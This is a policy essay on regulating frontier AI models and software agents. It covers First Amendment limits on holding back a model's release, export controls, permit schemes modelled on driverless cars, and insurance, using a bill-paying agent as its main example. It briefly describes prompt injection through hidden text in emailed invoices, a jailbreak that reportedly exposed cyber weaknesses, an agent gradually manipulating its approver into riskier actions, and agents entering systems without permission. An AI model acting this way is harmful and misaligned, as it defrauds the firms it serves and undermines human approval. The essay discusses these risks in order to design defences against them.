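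The closest precedent also concerned export licences. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech, but the appeals court didn't extend this to code that only a computer reads. The appeals court's decision isn't binding today. EFF, which fought those controls, thinks restrictions on models raise the same concerns, especially when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

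Courts have said little about whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", Courthouse News reported. But she found that the company's users had a right to receive that output and let the company argue on their behalf, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. A Georgia state court had earlier suggested that such output could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*. Because *Garcia* ended in a settlement, no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

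Users' right to receive information may be the best basis for challenging a hold on a model's release. A court would only need to find that the government had stopped people from receiving information, and wouldn't need to decide that a machine can speak.

The government's best answer is that it is regulating what a model can do, whatever the model says. A test of whether a model can break into a network doesn't concern anyone's opinions. If a court accepted this, it would apply a more lenient standard and might not require the safeguards. A test of whether a model will give instructions for making a biological weapon depends more on content, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher say that restrictions rarely meet that standard, but they think one on dangerous models could. This is partly because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid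 Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. Scher works at a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, but their reading of these cases seems reasonable.

A system like China's, which tests chatbots for political content, would almost certainly fail. Secrecy is also a problem, because if officials privately asked a company to change its model's political answers before release, the public might never know there was anything to challenge.

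### How the procedure compares with a driving permit

California's process for driverless taxis is somewhat imprecise, but a company can find out most of what it must do and who will judge it.

| | Driverless taxi in California | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published rules, though "unreasonable risk" has no definition | Classified test and unpublished framework |
| Who decides | The DMV, and the CPUC for passenger services | The NSA director decides which models are covered; the order names nobody to clear a release |
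| Public notice | Officials publish lists of permits and requests, and outsiders can object to the CPUC | None required; journalists published Commerce's letter four days after Anthropic received it |
| Time limit | The CPUC took about seven months over Waymo's last expansion | Up to 30 days of early access, then no limit on the period for trusted partners |
| Appeal | A company can ask for a hearing after a suspension | The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court |

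The federal procedure lacks nearly every safeguard required in the film censorship case. Commerce's letter put the burden on Anthropic, which had to obtain a licence before it could restore foreign access. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a company would mostly have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

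However, the informal process was much faster. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within 12 days of its limited release. A published procedure with a hearing might have taken months, and the developer could have had a newer model ready by then.

But speed did little to settle the facts about Fable. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as a narrow trick that revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses. The company added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses without a jailbreak. An examiner could have checked this by giving Fable and GPT-5.5 the same code and comparing what they found. War on the Rocks said the main failure was the lack of a trusted, standard way to evaluate such claims.

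Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the rest of the procedure. It could publish the deadline, the name of the official who decides, the kinds of ability it measures and the way to appeal without revealing the questions. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. A House bill would partly meet that condition by giving developers a hearing and setting expiry dates for orders.

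### Models beyond the government's reach

The order doesn't mention open-weight models. Since it defines covered models by their hacking ability, an American company that planned to publish its weights could presumably take part in the framework. A Chinese company has little reason to do so, and Commerce can't stop it from publishing weights in China.

Export law fits model weights better than it fits chatbots. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit because sending them abroad means sending the technology itself. Commerce might therefore have a stronger case for stopping an American company from publishing weights than it had for cutting off Fable's users. But it would have to act before publication, because export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available and no order can recall published copies.

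How much a hold achieves therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that to take only months, but a few months can still be useful if defenders get the model first. Suppose a new model can find 3,000 serious flaws in hospital software, and engineers can fix 20 a day. With 30 days of early access, they would fix 600. If attackers had to wait three months for an equally capable open-weight model, the engineers would fix about 1,800, and in six months they could fix them all. But the hold on Fable and Mythos took access away from many defenders along with everyone else. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a Transformer article by a supporter of government oversight of AI, argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all.

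In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, though it could regulate AI better at home. The events of June support both claims. One government letter made two of the world's most capable models unavailable in every country within hours, and a request delayed a third. Both holds lasted less than three weeks, and both worked because an American company ran the model on computers it controlled. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable, attackers had a substitute even during those weeks.

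## What a permit for software agents would require

Holding back a model also prevents every harmless use of it. A permit for software agents could instead apply only when someone connects a model to something it can damage, such as a bank account. California's permit for self-driving cars is a useful starting point because it covers a particular service in particular conditions.

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that reads the invoices a small firm receives by email, checks them against the firm's orders and pays about 50 of them a week from the firm's bank account. The vendor built the agent on a large AI developer's model and has 10,000 customers.

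| Element of the permit | Driverless taxi | Bill-paying agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible holder | The manufacturer | The model's developer, the vendor or the bank | Only once the law picks one |
| Stages | Miles with a safety driver, then without | Payments that a clerk approves, then payments that nobody does | Yes |
| Bounded domain | Places, speeds, weather and hours | Accounts, payees and amounts | Yes |
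| Safety case | Argument that the car drives safely enough | Argument that limits outside the model will hold | Yes, for narrow tasks |
| Incident reports | Crashes, stalls, hard braking and mileage | Wrong payments, blocked payments and total payments | Yes |
| Graded restrictions | Fewer cars or roads | Lower limits or known payees only | Yes |
| Ability to pay | Insurance, self-insurance or a bond | The same | Partly, because one fault can hit every customer |
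| New permission | Seven kinds of change | A new model, tool or spending limit | Partly, because models change often |

### Supervised payments

In the supervised stage, a clerk would approve each payment before the agent sent it. If clerks make a mistake in one payment in 2,000, then by the rule of three, about 6,000 supervised payments without an error would show with 95% confidence that the agent makes mistakes no more often than they do. One firm would need more than two years to make that many payments, but 100 firms would need only about eight days. At three minutes a payment, the checking would take 300 hours and might cost $9,000.

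Even an agent with a tenth of the clerks' error rate would fail this test about a quarter of the time. A regulator could instead accept at most one error in a trial of about 9,500 payments, which would be equally strong evidence. The clerks also have to notice the agent's mistakes. If they catch only 80% of them, the vendor needs 7,500 payments without a detected error.

Agents are easier to test than cars in one respect. The vendor can run its agent on thousands of old invoices for which the firms already know the right payment, without sending any money, and can repeat the test in an afternoon after every update.

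### Fraud that reaches every customer

Old invoices, or even a few thousand new ones, probably won't include a trick that nobody has tried yet. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Security researchers have used such attacks to make agents take unauthorized actions, according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*.

A criminal who finds hidden text that makes the agent pay the wrong account could email an invoice containing it to all 10,000 firms. If each firm lost $20,000 before anyone stopped the attack, the total would be $200 million. One such attack every five years would cost the average firm $4,000 a year. Ordinary mistakes would cost it only about $260 a year, if the agent got one in 2,000 payments wrong and each mistake cost $200 to correct. The supervised stage would therefore measure the risk of ordinary mistakes but miss the larger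 risk of an attack.

A spending limit would do more. Suppose the bank won't let the agent send more than $1,000 in total to accounts the firm has never paid before, unless a person confirms the payment by phone. The same attack could take at most $10 million, or an average of $200 per firm a year. The limit works even if nobody understands why the trick worked on the model, as long as the bank applies it on its own computers and the agent can't change it. Knight Capital had a limit too, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop its trading software.

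This also makes the safety case easier to write. The vendor would have to show that the agent can't raise its own limit, add a supplier to the list of known payees or answer the bank's phone call, not that its model resists every possible trick. An examiner can test each of these claims fairly directly, as with the maximum dose in the insulin app. An agent that answers all of a firm's email would have a much weaker safety case, because no simple limit separates a harmful message from a useful one.

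### Reports, restrictions and updates

The agent's equivalent of hard braking would be a payment that a clerk or a spending limit blocked. The vendor would also report the agent's total number of payments, so that officials could calculate the share that were blocked.

Restrictions would be easy to apply. An official could lower the limit, allow payments only to existing suppliers or bring back the clerk, and the vendor could change every agent's settings within minutes. California also lets emergency officials declare an area off limits, and a company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to Covington. Banks could similarly direct every agent to stop paying an account that criminals control.

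A Californian applicant can prove it can pay for harm with insurance, its own funds or a surety bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the applicant doesn't. For the attack above, the vendor would need $10 million of cover if the bank enforced the limit and $200 million if it didn't. Requiring proof of cover would therefore give vendors a strong reason to accept limits.

The requirement to get new approval after a change is harder to apply to software agents, because their underlying models change so often. If an official had to approve each change, firms would keep using old models with known weaknesses while they waited. A rule like the FDA's change control plans might work better. Firms would then need new approval only to raise an agent's limits or give it a new power, such as opening accounts.

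### Where agents differ from cars

A state owns most of its roads and can decide who drives on them. Nobody owns the internet in the same way, although the owners of many online services control access to them. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart lets outside agents in through its own gateway, and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorized bots, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*. These companies set terms for their own benefit, so a shop may turn away a safe agent because the agent compares prices.

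A driverless car is also hard to hide, while anyone with an open-weight model and a suitable computer can run an agent without telling anybody. Permits would still affect such an agent if it needed a bank's cooperation. They would do very little to stop an agent that breaks into computers, because its user wouldn't apply for a permit.

Cars face hostile people too. In 2023 activists stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California Assembly. But the activists had to walk up to each car, whereas a criminal can send the same invoice to 10,000 firms at almost no cost.

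A faulty update can also spread further among agents than within one company's fleet of cars, because several competing vendors may use the same model. An update to that model could introduce the same fault into all of their agents, so dividing work among vendors would give less protection than it appears to.

For a regulator, the biggest difference between cars and software agents may be that there is no known human error rate to compare the agents with. Police reports show roughly how often people crash, but no public body counts how often clerks pay the wrong bill. The figure of one in 2,000 is only an assumption, though a vendor could measure the real rate by auditing past payments. For an agent that negotiates a contract or manages someone's calendar, people may not agree on what counts as an error.

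### When a human approver exempts an agent

If only unsupervised agents needed a permit, a vendor could avoid the requirement by adding an "approve" button. Tesla's service in California similarly avoids the driverless rules by keeping a person in the driver's seat.

Suppose one bookkeeper has to approve 5,000 payments a week for 100 firms. If a proper check takes three minutes, the bookkeeper can do only 800 in a 40-hour week, and will either fall behind or approve most payments without looking. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call such approvals "meaningless rubber stamping". They also warn that a badly behaved agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

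A rule could limit how many payments one person may approve. California already limits remote drivers of heavy trucks to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, although it has no such limit for remote drivers of other automated vehicles. The vendor's records would make a limit on approvals easy to check, but they couldn't show whether the person was paying attention.

Testing the approver as well would be better. The vendor could slip ten false invoices into the queue and require the clerk to catch at least seven. A clerk who notices 90% of errors would pass about 99% of the time, and one who notices 20% would almost never pass. If the clerks failed, the agent would legally count as unsupervised. Airports test screeners similarly, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags.

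European data protection law also provides a model for this. It restricts some decisions that organizations make solely by automated means. Under regulators' guidelines, a token human check isn't enough to avoid the restrictions, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A rule for agents could use the same test, supported by the planted invoices.

### Scales of autonomy

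A law that treats supervised and unsupervised agents differently needs to define the difference. Feng and colleagues propose five levels based on the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who makes the plans and asks the agent for help. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver. At the highest, the user is an observer who can only watch and switch the agent off.

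One proposal for certifying software agents treats autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from ability, since a very capable agent can still be built to ask before every action. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which argues that the agent acts no more independently than a stated level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that agent in a particular environment. A new tool or environment would require a new certificate, though minor updates could be approved faster.

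This is the closest published proposal to a driving permit for agents. The outside body could be a government agency, a non-profit organization or a company, so the certificate wouldn't necessarily be official approval. The certificate would also set a maximum level of independence but not specify how much is acceptable for a given task. The FDA's possible ranking of medical software is more useful in this respect, because it is also based on how much harm a mistake could do.

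Other scales measure different things. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale from A0, where an agent may only observe, to A4, where it can act and delegate limited authority to other agents. At A2 a person must approve any consequential action, and at A3 the agent can act alone within set limits. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares many such scales, including one whose first two levels differ in whether a system can do a single automated task or a range of them.

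The bill-paying agent, which asks a person only about payments above its limit, would be at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale and A3 on the second scale. It might be only level 1 on the last scale, because it does a single task. A law requiring permits "from level 3" would be ambiguous unless it specified the scale.

### Identity numbers for agents

A bank can't apply special limits to an agent if it can't tell the agent from its owner, and it often can't when the owner has given the agent a password. Several governments are working on this problem.

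Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a code for an AI agent acting on their behalf, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). With the code, people would not have to hand over their entire digital identity, as *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) explains. The code would not make the agent a legal person. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes the plan as a modest extension of the system Estonians already use to let others act for them.

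At first, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, so the small firm in the example couldn't use the system. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's online government, called the draft incomplete and potentially dangerous, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). One of its managers said that an agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign that is as secure as a national identity card. This criticism seems right. A code, like a number plate, helps people find the owner but doesn't show how the agent will behave, and a criminal can copy it if it has no other protection.

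According to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), China published a national standard for connecting agents on 26 June 2026. It includes identity codes and a common system for managing them.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose standards are mostly voluntary, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for agents, according to *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026). That month it also published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), about a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was due to present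 its next steps on 10 November, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

### Rules on agents in December 2026

China has come closest to requiring permits for agents. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that separates decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization and those an agent may make alone. For sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls. Lower-risk uses, such as office work, will rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. The policy, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, reads more like instructions to regulators than a finished licensing system, and it leaves unclear whether paying bills would count as a sensitive or a lower-risk use.

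Chinese industry also has a voluntary pact, which twenty organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched on 4 November. It includes commitments on security, user protection and common standards, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). In January, Singapore published a governance framework for agents, which HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes as more bottom-up than China's.

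British regulators are mainly applying existing law. Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score* that the authorities for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a letter about personal agents on 16 November, urging companies to talk to them "early and openly". KBY Technologies, relying on two published accounts of the letter, says companies must check before launch whether their service needs authorization. Banks also keep their duties to customers who act through an agent.

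That check could matter a lot for the bill-paying agent. In Britain and the EU, a company that starts payments from customers' accounts at other banks generally needs authorization from a financial regulator, and must have professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. So the vendor might already need something like a permit, depending on how its agent reaches the accounts. The law firm Ashurst points out that a single fraud by a payment agent could concern all four British regulators.

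Britain may add more specific rules. Its data protection regulator has asked for evidence to help it write a statutory code, and said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* reports that the competition authority currently opposes sweeping new rules but expects businesses to have people regularly review how their agents perform.

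The EU's AI Act has no separate permit for agents. It covers them through its duties on general-purpose models and, from December 2027, its rules for high-risk uses. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply to the developers of the largest models, but don't require vendors to get approval before connecting one of these models to a bank account. Since January 2026, another California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that they aren't liable because the system acted autonomously. This makes lawsuits easier to win but doesn't restrict the release of agents.

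### Who should hold the permit

A driverless taxi company usually builds the driving system, runs the fleet and answers to the regulator. For software agents, these roles are often split among the model's developer, the agent's operator (here, the vendor) and whoever grants access, such as a bank.

| Holder | What it can see | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weaknesses shared by every agent built on its model | The model itself, if it runs on the developer's computers | Doesn't know every use |
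| Agent's operator | Instructions, tools and past mistakes | Its own agents | May be small, or hard to find |
| Bank, hospital or platform | Activity across many customers | Payments, orders or access to records | Can't see why the agent acted |

If the developer held the permit, regulators would deal with the fewest companies, but they would again have to approve a model without a defined use. The operator is the closest equivalent to a taxi company. It chooses the tools, knows what the agent is for and can report what went wrong. But thousands of firms may operate agents, and some will build their own in a few days.

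A bank can enforce limits on an agent's payments better than its customers can. If 1,000 customers use the same agent, the bank might see 1,000 payments to the same new account in one morning, while each customer sees only one. Governments already license banks, and American regulators hold brokers responsible for the trading software they connect to the market. A hospital could likewise let an agent draft a prescription but require a doctor to send it.

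Banks don't always have much reason to take on this work. Under American law on business wire transfers, the customer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on. If the law made banks pay for every mistake by an agent, they might refuse all agents or accept only their own. It might be better for the operator to hold the permit, report incidents and pay for its agent's mistakes, and for the bank to enforce the limits and pay if it fails to enforce them.

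This wouldn't work for an agent that enters systems without permission. OpenAI's agents didn't ask Hugging Face for access, and no bank or hospital could have stopped them. For such agents, the duty has to fall on the company running them, which in this case was also the model's developer.

### Liability and insurance without permits

People who want no permits at all can also cite the bill-paying agent. Money can fully make up for a lost payment but not for a pedestrian's death. The firm chose the agent, has a contract with the vendor and can find each payment in its bank records. Shavell's conditions for relying on liability are therefore mostly met, as long as the vendor can pay.

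Insurance could ensure that it can, and insurers might also set better limits than a regulator would. In the example, the $1,000 limit reduces a firm's expected loss from the attack by $3,800 a year, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount. A florist who rarely uses new suppliers would probably accept, while a builder who pays new subcontractors every week might prefer a higher limit and a higher premium. An official would have to choose one rule for both or study each trade. An insurer could also change its terms soon after a new kind of fraud appeared, without waiting for a change in regulation.

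The main difficulty is that all the firms could claim at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 homes against fire pays some claims every year, but one that covers these 10,000 firms might pay nothing for years and then owe $200 million. At $4,000 per firm, it would collect $40 million a year, so an attack at the end of the second year would cost $120 million more than it had collected. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. With the $1,000 limit, the claims would total only $10 million, which is much easier to insure. But insurers would then need banks to enforce the limit, which might require a law.

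Liability rules also affect who is covered. China's Supreme People's Court uses a fault-based approach for generative AI software and a stricter one for AI in physical machines, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Under a fault-based rule, if a vendor had taken reasonable care, neither it nor its liability insurer would owe customers anything after a clever attack, so customers would need their own insurance.

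If a government made insurance compulsory, insurers would decide which agents could operate, much as a permit office would. But they would have little reason to consider untraceable harm or losses above the policy's maximum. Insurance is therefore a good substitute for a permit when an agent can only lose its own customer's money, but a poor one when it can order drugs for patients or attack strangers' computers.
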